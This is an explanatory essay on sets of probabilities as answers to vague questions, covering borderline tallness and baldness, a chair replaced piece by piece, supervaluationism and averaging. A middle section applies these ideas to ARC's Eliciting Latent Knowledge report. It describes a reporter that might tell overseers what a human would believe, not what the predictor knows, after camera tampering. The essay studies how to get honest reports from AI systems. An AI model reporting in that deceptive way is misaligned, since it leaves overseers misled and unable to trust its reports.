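# Sets of probabilities as answers to questions that have no determinate answer

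## Uncertain questions, indeterminate questions and sets of probabilities

A credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The usual theory of rational belief gives a person exactly one credence for each claim. A minority of philosophers and statisticians think that a set of probability functions describes some states of belief better. They developed this idea mostly for questions on which evidence is scarce. A newer and less familiar use is for questions on which the evidence may be complete and the difficulty comes from the concepts.

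### A coin and a man of middling height

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup before anybody looks. A credence of 0.5 is a good answer to the question of whether it landed heads. Once someone lifts the cup and sees the coin, their credence changes to 1 or 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives a man who is 1.8 metres tall as a borderline case of "tall". He is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and neither measurement nor analysis of the concept will settle the question. We can still reasonably assign a probability of 0.5 to his being tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry describes a model in which the threshold for "tall" follows a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The probability that a man's height exceeds the threshold is then 0.5 at 180 centimetres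 and about 0.84 at 185. The probability shows how deep in the borderline region a man is, but there is no hidden fact to uncover about whether a borderline man is tall.

An indeterminate question, then, is one whose concepts leave the answer open even for someone who knows every relevant fact. It takes some care to tell such questions from merely hard ones. A boy may look like a borderline case of "obese" only because people are judging by eye; his mother can work out his body mass index, and after that consult a weight-for-height chart, and each step may decide the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a relative borderline case and keeps the name "absolute" for cases that no possible inquiry could decide. People also err in the other direction. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question without an answer, yet one can find the place by following the rib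 cage to its end. (Some philosophers, the epistemicists, think the same of all vague words: "tall" has a sharp boundary, and we cannot find it.)

Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. A speaker who says "child" can clear up the ambiguity by explaining that she meant "offspring" and not "young person". She can't settle in the same way whether a borderline young person is a child. If she announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen, she replaces the ordinary concept with a more precise one.

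### What a credal set is

A probability function assigns a number to each claim in a given collection. It assigns 1 to claims that must be true and 0 to claims that cannot be true. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one state of belief or one report. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest number that any function in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest.

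Here is a credal set with three members, covering two claims about tomorrow's weather.

| | Rain in London | Rain in Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Function 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Function 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lower and upper probability | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.5 |

The three functions give "No rain in London" probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so its lower probability is 0.4, which is 1 minus the upper probability of rain. The same relation holds between every claim and its negation, for every credal set. Someone who insists on a single probability of rain in London can compute a midpoint credence either by taking the middle of the range, which gives 0.4, or by averaging the three functions, which gives about 0.43.

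The lower and upper probabilities also omit information. The London and Madrid ranges overlap, so a reader who saw only the ranges could not tell where rain is more likely. Yet every function in the set makes rain 0.1 more probable in London than in Madrid. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the usual rule for reading a credal set: whatever is true of all its members is true of the believer. By that rule, this believer thinks rain is more likely in London. The rule does not give an exact credence for rain in London, and on this view the believer doesn't have one.

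The convex hull of a set contains its members and all their weighted averages. Mixing two parts of function 1 with one part of function 2 gives London 0.3, and including all such mixtures gives London every value from 0.2 to 0.6. The lower and upper probabilities don't change, so you can't tell from them whether the hull was taken. But taking the hull can add probabilities that no original member assigns. If some members give a claim 0 and the rest give it 1, the hull also contains functions that give it 0.5, the same value that suited the coin.

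The vacuous set, at the far end, contains every probability function and so rules nothing out. Under it, any claim that could be true and could be false has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

### Thin evidence and unresolved opinion

The most common argument for credal sets starts with cases where the evidence is poor. Mahtani's example is whether it will snow in London on a New Year's Day some years away. A person might reasonably put the probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 but have no grounds for saying 0.35. Mahtani reports that the philosopher James Joyce goes further and holds that a belief should be no sharper than the evidence requires, so a credence of exactly 0.35 would be irrational here. The same reasoning distinguishes two coins that would get the same credence if credences had to be single numbers. Your credence in heads should be 0.5 for a coin you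 know is fair, but on some versions of the view it should range from 0 to 1 for a coin whose bias you know nothing about.

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did most to spread the term "imprecise probability", worked with betting prices. Following C. A. B. Smith, he dropped the older theory's assumption that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on the subject explains that a person's highest buying price can then be lower than their lowest selling price. For example, someone might pay up to 10p for a ticket that pays one pound if it snows, sell it for no less than 40p, and prefer not to trade at prices in between. Those two prices are the lower and upper probabilities of snow. Several different credal sets can produce the same prices.

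A set of probability functions can mean two different things, and the philosopher Isaac Levi spent years insisting on the distinction. On one reading, the believer has a single exact credence that nobody, perhaps not even the believer, can measure well, and each function is a guess at it. Levi calls this imprecision. On the other reading, which he calls indeterminacy, the believer has no single exact credence, and all the functions in the set are permissible for use in weighing a decision. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) maintains that indeterminacy need not come from confusion about one's own mind, because a person can judge that, on the evidence, naming one number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

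The difference matters when we assess people's choices. Levi uses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with thirty red balls and sixty more that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. His credal set contains every probability function that gives red 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them, when asked separately, would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red. Someone who has both preferences and one hidden credence has therefore made a mistake. On Levi's own reading there need be no mistake, because each preferred bet is best under some permissible function.

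Levi uses "indeterminacy" to describe the probability judgment. The question about his urn is itself determinate, because the urn holds a definite number of black balls that anyone could take out and count.

Bas van Fraassen put more weight on opinions that a person has never fully formed. Someone who thinks rain more likely than not may have no view on whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.7. Van Fraassen's *Vague expectation value loss* (2006) models such a vague opinion as a set of probability functions, which he called the person's "representor". The set gives the opinion only a lower and an upper bound.

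Neither argument applies to the man of 1.8 metres. The evidence about his height is as good as it can be, and a person who has thought about the question can be settled in the view that he is a borderline case. If a set of probabilities is the right answer to "Is he tall?", the reason must come from the theory of vagueness.

### One function for each precisification

A precisification is one acceptable way of making a vague concept exact, so that every case gets a yes or a no. "At least 178 centimetres" is a precisification of "tall" for a man, and so are "at least 180" and "at least 182". "At least 120" is not, because it would count plainly short men as tall. "Acceptable" has borderline cases too, such as "at least 175", and this is somewhat awkward for any theory built on precisifications.

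Supervaluationism, which Fine (1975) defended in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, evaluates a vague sentence on each of its precisifications, the ways of making it completely precise. The sentence is true if and only if it is true on all of them. It is determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate if they disagree. Fine argues for this approach with the example of a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indeterminate. But "The blob is pink and red" is false, since no way of sharpening the two words lets both apply. Suppose the blob is also a borderline case of "small". Then "The blob is pink and small" is indeterminate, although it too joins two indeterminate sentences. A method that first labels each sentence "indeterminate" and then combines the labels cannot get both results, but a method that evaluates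 the whole sentence on each precisification can.

*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich 2026), however, treats requiring unanimity as one of several rules for combining the verdicts of different precisifications, much as a committee can choose among voting rules. We can also report the verdicts without combining them. The proposal does this by answering an indeterminate question with a credal set that has one probability function for each precisification.

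Before a man is measured, a person might have credences of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 that he is at least 178, 180 and 182 centimetres tall. If those heights are the cutoffs in three precisifications of "tall", the answer to "Is he tall?" is a set of three functions giving 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If he turns out to be 190 centimetres, all three functions go to 1 and the answer is yes. If he is 181, they go to 1, 1 and 0 and stay there, because the measurement removes all the uncertainty about his height but not the disagreement about whether he is tall. With the coin under the cup, all the functions give heads 0.5 whatever their precisification of "tall", and they all change together when the cup comes off.

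The set therefore distinguishes the borderline man from the coin, whereas averaging its functions would give 0.5 for both. Fine's point about the blob doesn't require a set, however, because if every function gives "pink and red" a probability of 0, so does their average.

*How to Read a Representor*, by Elliott, distinguishes two views of what a set of probabilities describes. On the first, a person's degrees of belief are themselves vague, and each function in the set is one way of making the description of that person's mind more precise. On the second, which Elliott finds in a 2014 paper by Williams, the functions are the exact attitudes a person may rationally hold towards an indeterminate claim. The proposal is closer to the second view. Elliott's main objection is to the first, when the set covers a wide range. A person with a credence of 0.339 behaves much like one with a credence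 of 0.341, and it is easy to imagine somebody in between. It is hard to imagine a state that resembles both certainty that a claim is true and certainty that it is false. The objection seems fair as psychology, but it has less force against a report that lists the answer under each acceptable meaning, at least until somebody has to act on the report.

### A reporter for an AI system

The question matters in practice for AI safety research, where people want to ask a system what it knows and get an honest answer. The best-known statement of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. Some actions might lead to a picture of a safe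 diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera. If the predictor can forecast the faked picture, it must contain information about the tampering. ARC therefore adds a reporter, a part trained to answer questions about what the predictor's model of the world represents. An overseer, the person or body that decides what to permit, reads the answers.

The reporter is meant to translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms. People think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, but the predictor may only have a record of what is at each point in space. An honest reporter finds the diamond in that record and gives its location in those human terms. Christiano and colleagues worry mainly about a reporter that instead works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two reporters give identical answers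 to questions simple enough for people to check, so training on those questions may produce either.

This sort of translation needs a rule that maps each physical state to one human description. There is nearly always one sensible rule for "the diamond is in the vault". But a vague concept has a different rule for each way of making the concept precise, and these rules disagree in exactly the borderline cases.

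ARC recognized the difficulty but set it aside. Its report aims for "narrow" elicitation, meaning answers to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was going on. It explicitly excludes "definitional ambiguity" and advises researchers to ignore most border cases. For example, if an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, the reporter need not be able to say whether it is really a strawberry, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. The reporter should still be able to say that the thing did not grow on a plant. The report treats a chair replaced piece by piece similarly, and it gives reasons for thinking that a reporter restricted in this way might be enough for safety.

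Focusing on clear cases is a sensible way to choose research problems, since a method that fails on them is no use on unclear ones. But a trained reporter will still produce some output when an overseer asks about a borderline case. A reporter passes ARC's test if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. In a borderline case, neither "yes" nor "no" is unambiguously worse, so the reporter could give either with complete confidence and pass.

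## A chair replaced piece by piece: one probability function per precisification

ARC's report sets borderline cases aside but discusses what a reporter should answer in some of them. The most detailed example is a chair. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as physical fields, which change from moment to moment. Its overseers think of a chair as a solid object that stays the same. One of them asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago.

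If nobody has touched the chair, the reporter should say it is the same chair, even though nothing in the predictor's description stayed the same. If someone secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to say that this is the same chair and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues accept that if someone replaces the whole chair between 7:05 and 7:06, one tiny piece at a time, it is less clear whether to call it the "same" chair. But they point out that it is still plainly wrong to say it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

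They solve this by asking why the chair looks the same. An untouched chair looks the same because chairs don't change much in a minute, whereas a swapped or rebuilt one does because somebody chose the new parts to match. They take the same approach to the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced over many years. They don't much care whether it is the same ship, provided the reporter can tell these explanations apart.

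That is probably enough for catching an intruder, but it doesn't answer the overseer's question. Sometimes the answer matters for its own sake, for instance if the chair is an heirloom that someone has promised to return. Even ARC's diamond can raise the problem. A footnote in the report contrasts a thief who steals the diamond and leaves a fake with one who swaps its carbon atoms one by one over many years, which the report calls a "non-central example" of robbery. In the second case, whether anyone has robbed the vault is also a borderline question.

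A reporter that must say yes or no could follow a rule for settling such cases, but List and colleagues prove that the only rules satisfying four conditions are those that copy the verdicts of one fixed precisification. The rule must work whatever the verdicts of the different precisifications are. Its own verdicts must be logically coherent and leave no gaps. Where the precisifications agree about everything, it must agree with them. And its verdict on a sentence must depend only on their verdicts on that sentence.

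Majority voting, for example, can violate coherence. Suppose a repaired chair is "the same chair" on two of three precisifications and "an antique" on two of the three, but is both on only one. The majority then accepts each description but rejects the claim that both apply. Settling some sentences first and deducing the rest avoids this, but the answer about the chair may then depend on which sentences are settled first. A yes-or-no reporter that meets the four conditions has in effect adopted one exact meaning of "same chair", and the overseer cannot know which.

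### Building the set

ARC's report uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, to show how an honest reporter would calculate a probability. People in that world talk about objects, and each kind of object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. To find the probability that an object is at some place, the reporter looks up the object's pattern and adds up the probabilities that the predictor assigns to the histories with that pattern there.

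"Same chair" has no single pattern to look up, but the reporter can do the same sum once for each precisification. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 that nobody has touched the chair, 0.2 that someone has replaced 30% of its parts, 0.2 that someone has replaced 60%, and 0.1 that someone has replaced all of them. We will use three precisifications of "same chair", called strict, middle and loose.

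| | 0% replaced | 30% replaced | 60% replaced | 100% replaced | Probability of "same chair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Strict: no part replaced | yes | no | no | no | 0.5 |
| Middle: under half replaced | yes | yes | no | no | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Loose: not all replaced | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9 |

The reporter's answer is a credal set of three probability functions, which give "same chair" probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. All three assign the same probability to someone having replaced 30% of the parts, because that number comes from the predictor. They differ only in which outcomes count as "the same chair".

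*Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023) explains that an admissible precisification makes all the words of a language exact together, so that related terms still fit one another. A function that counts the 60% chair as the same chair must also count the original chair as still in the room, and must not count the thing in the room as a different chair. This is why there is one function for each way of sharpening the whole language, instead of a separate list of numbers for each phrase.

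In the comments on Williams's blog post *Degrees of belief and supervaluations* (2007), a reader had already suggested using one classical probability function for every admissible precisification. Williams took this to mean that a vague sentence partly expresses several exact propositions, and that we could use the smallest or the largest of their probabilities as the probability of the sentence. Those are the lower and upper probabilities of the credal set.

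Now suppose the only danger is that a thief takes the whole chair and leaves a copy, and the predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. The chair will then be either untouched or wholly replaced. Under all three precisifications, it is the same chair only if it is untouched, so the probability of "same chair" is 0.7 under each.

The midpoint credence is 0.7 in both situations, so an overseer who receives only that number can't tell a possible theft from a possible gradual replacement. The difference affects what they should do next. Finding out exactly what happened to the chair will give them a definite answer in the theft case, but in the replacement case there is a 40% chance that they will learn every fact about the parts and still have no definite answer.

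The numbers depend on which precisifications are on the list. Few people think that one new screw makes a new chair, so we might reject the strict precisification. The set would then contain only 0.7 and 0.9, and the lower probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 even though we had learned nothing new about the chair. Somebody has to draw up the list, and an overseer who doesn't know what is on it can learn little from the range.

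### What the range measures

An outcome makes the answer determinately yes only if it counts as "yes" on every precisification (strict, middle and loose). The probability of a determinate yes therefore can't exceed the probability that any one function gives to "yes", so it is at most the lower probability. Likewise, the probability of a determinate no is at most 1 minus the upper probability.

In all remaining outcomes the question is indeterminate. Write L and U for the lower and upper probabilities. Then

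probability of indeterminacy = 1 − probability of a determinate yes − probability of a determinate no ≥ 1 − L − (1 − U) = U − L.

So the width of the range is a minimum for the probability that the question has no determinate answer.

The chair's precisifications are nested. Any chair that counts as the same under the strict one also counts under the middle one, and any that counts under the middle one also counts under the loose one. An outcome that passes the strict test therefore passes them all, so the probability of a determinate yes is the lower probability, 0.5. The probability of a determinate no is 0.1. The width, 0.4, therefore equals the probability of indeterminacy, which the table confirms: 0.2 for a 30% replacement plus 0.2 for a 60% replacement. With the thief the width is 0, as it should be. The equality can fail when precisifications are not nested, as with "the seat is original"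 and "the legs are original". The range may then be narrow even though the question is very likely to be indeterminate.

In *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, Lawry (2015) gets a pair of numbers by doing the steps in the opposite order. Lawry first marks a sentence as true, borderline or false in each possible state of affairs, and then brings in probabilities. The lower number is the probability that the sentence is true, and the upper number is the probability that it is not false. The gap between them is always the probability of a borderline case, even if precisifications cross. For the chair, the numbers are again 0.5 and 0.9. Lawry also defines a midpoint, again 0.7 for the chair, which divides the probability of a borderline case equally between true and false.

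Lawry's pair is better for someone who only wants to know how likely a borderline case is. But it omits the answer under each meaning, which an overseer with a particular meaning in mind needs. The two methods can give different ranges for the same question, so a reporter's designers should state which one they used.

The probability of indeterminacy could be useful even on ARC's view of safety. Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter needn't give correct answers in ambiguous cases, because something has already gone wrong if it is ever ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy. An overseer who accepts this would want a warning when such a case is likely. Unlike a confident yes or no, a wide range of probabilities for "Are these people alive?" would provide that warning, if the range was wide because the concept of being alive is vague.

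### The same chair or not the same chair

Reporting a separate range for each claim, 0.5 to 0.9 for "same chair" and 0.1 to 0.5 for "not the same chair", would save space but lose some of the information in the set, as with rain in London and Madrid. If we know the probabilities of X and Y but not how X and Y are related, the probability of "X or Y" is at least the larger of the two probabilities and at most their sum or 1, whichever is less (Bradley 2019, *Imprecise Probabilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If we apply those limits to the two ranges, the probability of "same or not the same" could be anything from 0.5 to 1. But it is 1 on all three functions (0.5 + 0.5, 0.7 + 0.3 and 0.9 + 0.1).

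Any reader could correct that without help, but the loss is harder to repair when the connection comes from the meaning of the words. Suppose we know that someone has replaced 30% of chair A and 60% of chair B. Neither is the same chair as before on the strict precisification, only A is on the middle one, and both are on the loose one. "A is the same chair" and "B is the same chair" each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Yet "B is the same chair and A is not" has probability 0 on all three functions. The two ranges are identical, so nobody could work this out from them.

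Some philosophers and logicians don't accept that "same or not the same" is certain. List and colleagues describe the objection: if it isn't true that the king is bald, and isn't true that he is not bald, why should "The king is bald or not bald" be true? Strong Kleene logic avoids this problem by computing the status of a compound sentence from the status of its parts. An "or" sentence is true only if at least one part is true. If both parts are borderline, so is the whole sentence. When we put the chair's numbers into Lawry's formulas for this logic, "same or not the same" gets a lower probability of only 0.6, and "same and not the same" gets an upper probability of 0.4.

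Lawry thinks the choice between the two treatments is rather subjective, and reports that experiments on how people talk have given mixed results. In one, Ripley found evidence that people are willing to accept contradictions about borderline cases. This may be only weak evidence against the credal set. Someone who says a half-rebuilt chair both is and isn't the same chair may well mean that it is in one sense and isn't in another. The credal set can represent that, because its functions give different answers and no function contradicts itself.

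### Averaging the set into one function

The most serious rival to the set of probabilities is a weighted average. In *Quantitative supervaluationism*, Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) give each precisification a weight for how admissible it is, with the weights adding up to 1. The value of a sentence is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true. They prove that these values obey the laws of probability.

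This method can handle a man drifting off to sleep, just as it handles Fine's blob. It can give "He is awake and he is asleep" the value 0 and "He is awake or he is asleep" the value 1. The case for a credal set therefore can't rest on "same or not the same", because an average also treats that correctly.

If the three precisifications have equal weight, "same chair" is true to degree 2/3 when someone has replaced 30% of the parts and to degree 1/3 when they have replaced 60%. If we are also uncertain how many parts they have replaced, we weight these degrees by the predictor's probabilities and get 0.5 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.7, the same number as for the thief.

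A defender of weights could refuse to take this last step. The reporter would then give a probability of 0.5 that "same chair" is wholly true, 0.2 that it is true to degree 2/3, 0.2 that it is true to degree 1/3, and 0.1 that it is false. This distinguishes repair from theft, and some overseers might find it easier to read than a credal set. But it still depends on the choice of weights. If the strict precisification had a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the overall value would be 0.65 instead of 0.7, and it is hard to see what fact about chairs or English would justify choosing one set of weights over the other. Iacona and Iaquinto argue that there is nothing conceptually wrong with degrees of admissibility. They may be right, but a designer would still need a way to find those degrees.

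Schwarz (2014) objects to averaging in general in *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, a short essay on beliefs that no single probability function fits. One complaint is that averages "make nonsense of the precautions" a person might take because their credences are imprecise. For example, an overseer who reads 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has a reason to settle with the chair's owner, before anyone looks, how much repair is acceptable. Such an agreement would achieve nothing if the danger were a thief, and an overseer who has only the average can't tell whether it is worth making.

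Schwarz also complains that an average changes "in mysterious ways" when the functions behind it are updated on evidence. In the chair example, it makes no difference whether we average before or after learning a plain fact about the parts, because all three functions give that fact the same probability. The order can matter when the evidence is vague. Suppose a carpenter tells the reporter that it is the same chair, and we treat the remark as certain. The probability that nobody has touched the chair rises from 0.5 to 1 on the strict precisification, to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, on the middle one, and to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, on the loose one. The average of these is about 0.76. Averaging first and then updating on the remark gives 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

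The results differ because updating the average also changes the weights. The carpenter's remark was most probable on the loose precisification, so that precisification gains weight, as though the remark were evidence that the loose meaning is the right one. An epistemicist, who thinks that one precisification is correct, can accept this, and so can someone who takes the weights to be guesses about how the carpenter uses the word. But if all the precisifications are equally good, it's hard to say what the new weights measure.

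Averaging can also create correlations that are in none of the functions being averaged, a problem Bradley discusses for groups of people who disagree. Suppose two such chairs are in different rooms, and what happens to one has nothing to do with what happens to the other. The probability that both are the same chairs as before is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the strict precisification, 0.49 on the middle one and 0.81 on the loose one, which averages to about 0.52. But the average for each chair is 0.7, so if the chairs were independent on the averaged function, the probability would be only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Because it is higher, learning that one chair is the same as before raises the averaged probability that the other is too.

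### A chair known to be half replaced

Suppose we know that someone has replaced exactly half of the chair's parts. Then "It is the same chair" has probability 0 on the strict precisification and also on the middle one, which requires that under half of the parts have been replaced. It has probability 1 on the loose one. The set contains only the values 0 and 1, even though we know everything there is to know about the parts.

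The convex hull of this set includes every value from 0 to 1. That is also the range of the vacuous set, which people use to represent total ignorance, as when someone has no idea whether a thief has been in the room. A reporter that sends the overseer "between 0 and 1" could therefore mean that it has complete information about the chair or that it has none.

This is a serious difficulty because convexity is often part of the definition of a credal set. *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022), a paper on reasoning software, defines a credal set as a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the vacuous set as the one that contains every distribution. It also notes that a credal set can be specified by its extreme points. For a yes-or-no question, the extreme points of the vacuous set are "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Under this definition,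 an engineer who entered those two answers for the half-replaced chair would have specified the vacuous set, which represents total ignorance.

Levi also argued that credal sets should be convex. Bradley observes that this conflicts with the argument about independence. In the example of the two rooms, they conflict because the convex hull of that set includes the average that links the two chairs.

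The same confusion can arise without any averaging. Lawry points out that "true on all precisifications" and "true on some" have the same mathematics as possibility theory, in which the middle value means "unknown" instead of "borderline". In Lawry's example, Ethel's height lies between the limit for being definitely short and the limit for being definitely not short. If we know this, we are certain that she is borderline short. Since the formulas are the same for both meanings, a report has to make clear whether the middle value means "borderline" or "unknown".

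One remedy is to keep the original set instead of taking its hull. Each of the three functions for the half-replaced chair gives "same chair" a probability of either 0 or 1. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) quotes from Joyce the usual rule that whatever all the functions share is true of the believer. By this rule, the believer regards the matter as settled once somebody fixes the meaning. Taking the hull removes this opinion, because the hull includes functions that give "same chair" a probability of 0.5.

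Leaving out the averages distinguishes the half-replaced chair from total ignorance, but not from conflicting evidence. Suppose one camera shows an untouched chair and another shows a thief carrying it away, and a designer keeps one function for each camera because there is no way to decide between them. This set also gives only the values 0 and 1. Yet the question has a determinate answer, and looking under the seat for the maker's mark might reveal it.

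Labels deal with both problems. The reporter could answer: "No, if every part must be original; no, if more than half must be; yes, if one original part is enough." For the conflicting recordings, the reporter would use the labels to name the cameras. An overseer who reads the labels can tell whether to look for better evidence or decide what they mean by "same chair". The choice between a convex set and a labelled one also affects how a scoring rule can reward an honest report.

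Labels remove any reason to ban convex sets altogether. Suppose that, for the chair with four possible histories, the predictor can say only that the probability of a 30% replacement is between 0.1 and 0.3, with the probability that nobody touched the chair making up the difference. The strict precisification now has a range from 0.4 to 0.6, while the middle and loose ones still have 0.7 and 0.9. Averages within the strict range are harmless because they represent uncertainty about what happened. But if we merge all three precisifications into one range from 0.4 to 0.9, its width of 0.5 no longer gives the probability of indeterminacy, which could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

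## A borderline bald man: rival accounts of what to believe

Suppose we know that Harry has exactly 5,739 hairs on his head. Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* uses that number for a man who may be a borderline case of "bald", and we will assume that Harry is one. A precisification of "bald" sets the largest number of hairs a bald man can have. Harry is bald if that cutoff is 5,739 or more; otherwise he isn't. The credal set therefore gives "Harry is bald" only the values 0 and 1, as it did for the half-replaced chair.

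Other theories of vagueness lead to other answers. On two of them, we should have an intermediate credence, such as 0.5, that the man is bald. On another, we should have a special kind of half-belief. On a fourth, we should give no credence either to his being bald or to his not being bald.

### A hidden cutoff, or degrees of truth

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think Harry's case is like that of the coin under the cup, except that nobody will ever find out the answer. On their view, a credence of 0.5 that Harry is bald expresses ordinary uncertainty about where the hidden cutoff for "bald" is.

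Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, sets out a short argument for epistemicism. Applied to Harry, it starts from the premise that either he is bald or he isn't. If he is, it is a fact that he is bald, and if he isn't, it is a fact that he isn't. So there is a fact about whether Harry is bald, even if nobody can know it. Field accepts the first premise but rejects the next two, because "it is a determinate fact that Harry is bald" is a stronger claim than "Harry is bald". Field also objects that epistemicists treat a borderline case like the interior of a black hole, where physics may imply that there are facts nobody can ever learn, and it is hard to believe that baldness is like that.

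Combinations of claims are a sharper test. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, describes two coins, one borderline shiny and the other borderline old. If our credence in each description is 0.5 and the two are independent, our credence that both apply should be 0.25. Our credence that ten such claims are all true should be below 0.001. MacFarlane finds this wrong, since it seems reasonable to half-believe the combined claim that the first coin is shiny and the second is old. An epistemicist could reply that people often overestimate the probability of combined claims in ordinary cases too.

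Degree theorists can avoid the problem. They hold that truth itself comes in degrees, so "Harry is bald" might be true to degree 0.5. In the usual versions of this view, a conjunction is as true as its least true part, so a conjunction of two half-true claims is also half true.

According to Lawry, the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith proposes that our degree of belief in a sentence should be its expected truth value, the kind of weighted average that gave 0.7 for the chair. If we count borderline cases as true to degree 0.5, our credence that Harry is bald is 0.5, because we know his hair count and have nothing to average. Sam always wears a hat, so we don't know how much hair he has. Suppose the probability is 0.3 that he is clearly bald, 0.2 that he is clearly not bald, and 0.5 that he is borderline. Our credence that Sam is bald is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is also Lawry's midpoint.

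The rule for "and" has its own problems. MacFarlane adapts an example from Rosanna Keefe in which Tek and Tim are both borderline tall. Tek is tall to degree 0.5, and Tim, who is shorter, is tall to degree 0.4. "Tek is not tall" is then also true to degree 0.5, so "Tim is tall and Tek is not" gets 0.4, the same as "Tim and Tek are both tall". But no way of drawing the line makes the shorter man tall and the taller man not tall. Every function in the credal set gives "Tim is tall and Tek is not" a probability of 0.

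*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* objects to combining vagueness and uncertainty in one number, because two people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief may rationally decide differently. Suppose a film director needs a clearly bald actor. Sam's brother also wears a hat, but he is certainly either clearly bald or clearly not bald, with equal probability. It may be worth paying his fare to an audition but not Harry's, even though the credence that he is bald is 0.5 for each man. A degree theorist can reply, correctly, that the director should ask whether each man is clearly bald, and that the credence for Harry is then 0. But an overseer won't always think to ask that question.

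### Schiffer's second kind of belief

Stephen Schiffer keeps the 0.5 for Harry but says it measures a different attitude. As MacFarlane explains, Schiffer distinguishes "standard partial belief", which we have when we are uncertain, from "vagueness-related partial belief", which is a kind of ambivalence. We feel drawn both to calling Harry bald and to calling him not bald, without thinking that either is determinately true.

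A person has a standard and a vague degree of belief in both a claim and its negation, and these four numbers must sum to 1. For Harry, the standard beliefs in "bald" and "not bald" are both 0, and the vague ones might both be 0.5. For Sam's brother, the vague beliefs are both 0, and the standard ones might both be 0.5.

Schiffer can't explain the difference by saying we think Harry's case has no determinate answer, because his theory is supposed to explain indeterminacy in terms of these attitudes. Instead, he distinguishes the two kinds of belief by the rules they should follow. Standard beliefs should follow the rules of probability, at least in part, and vague ones should follow a degree theorist's rules. So Schiffer has the same trouble with Tek and Tim.

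MacFarlane also shows that the rules can fail when someone is unsure of the facts as well. For example, John is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is. Some of the possibilities are clear cases and others are borderline.

| | Standard belief that it is so | Standard belief that it isn't | Vague belief that it is so | Vague belief that it isn't | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1 |
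| Mary is tall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Frank is bald and Mary is tall | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

The last row follows from principles that Schiffer uses in a worked example, but it violates his basic law that the four numbers sum to 1. MacFarlane still finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief promising. But a designer who wanted to build a reporter on it would need rules that work for every combination of claims.

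### Credences that sum to less than 1

Field proposes that our credence in a claim should be the probability that it is determinately true. Write P for an ordinary probability function and Q for the person's credences. Then

Q(A) = P(determinately A).

If we are certain that Harry is borderline, our credence that he is bald is 0, and so is our credence that he isn't. Our credence that he is bald or not bald is still 1, because Field keeps classical logic and "bald or not bald" is determinately true. For Sam, our credences are 0.3 in "bald" and 0.2 in "not bald". The remaining 0.5 measures how far we regard the question as indeterminate. For Sam's brother, the two credences sum to 1, and Q is an ordinary probability function.

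Field starts from the view that speculating about whether Harry is bald is misguided once we know that he is borderline. A credence of 0.5 looks like a guess when there is nothing to guess. Field thinks we can reject both the claim that Harry is bald and the claim that he is not, while being certain that one or the other holds. He replies that this seems odd only if we assume that anyone who accepts classical logic must also use classical probabilities.

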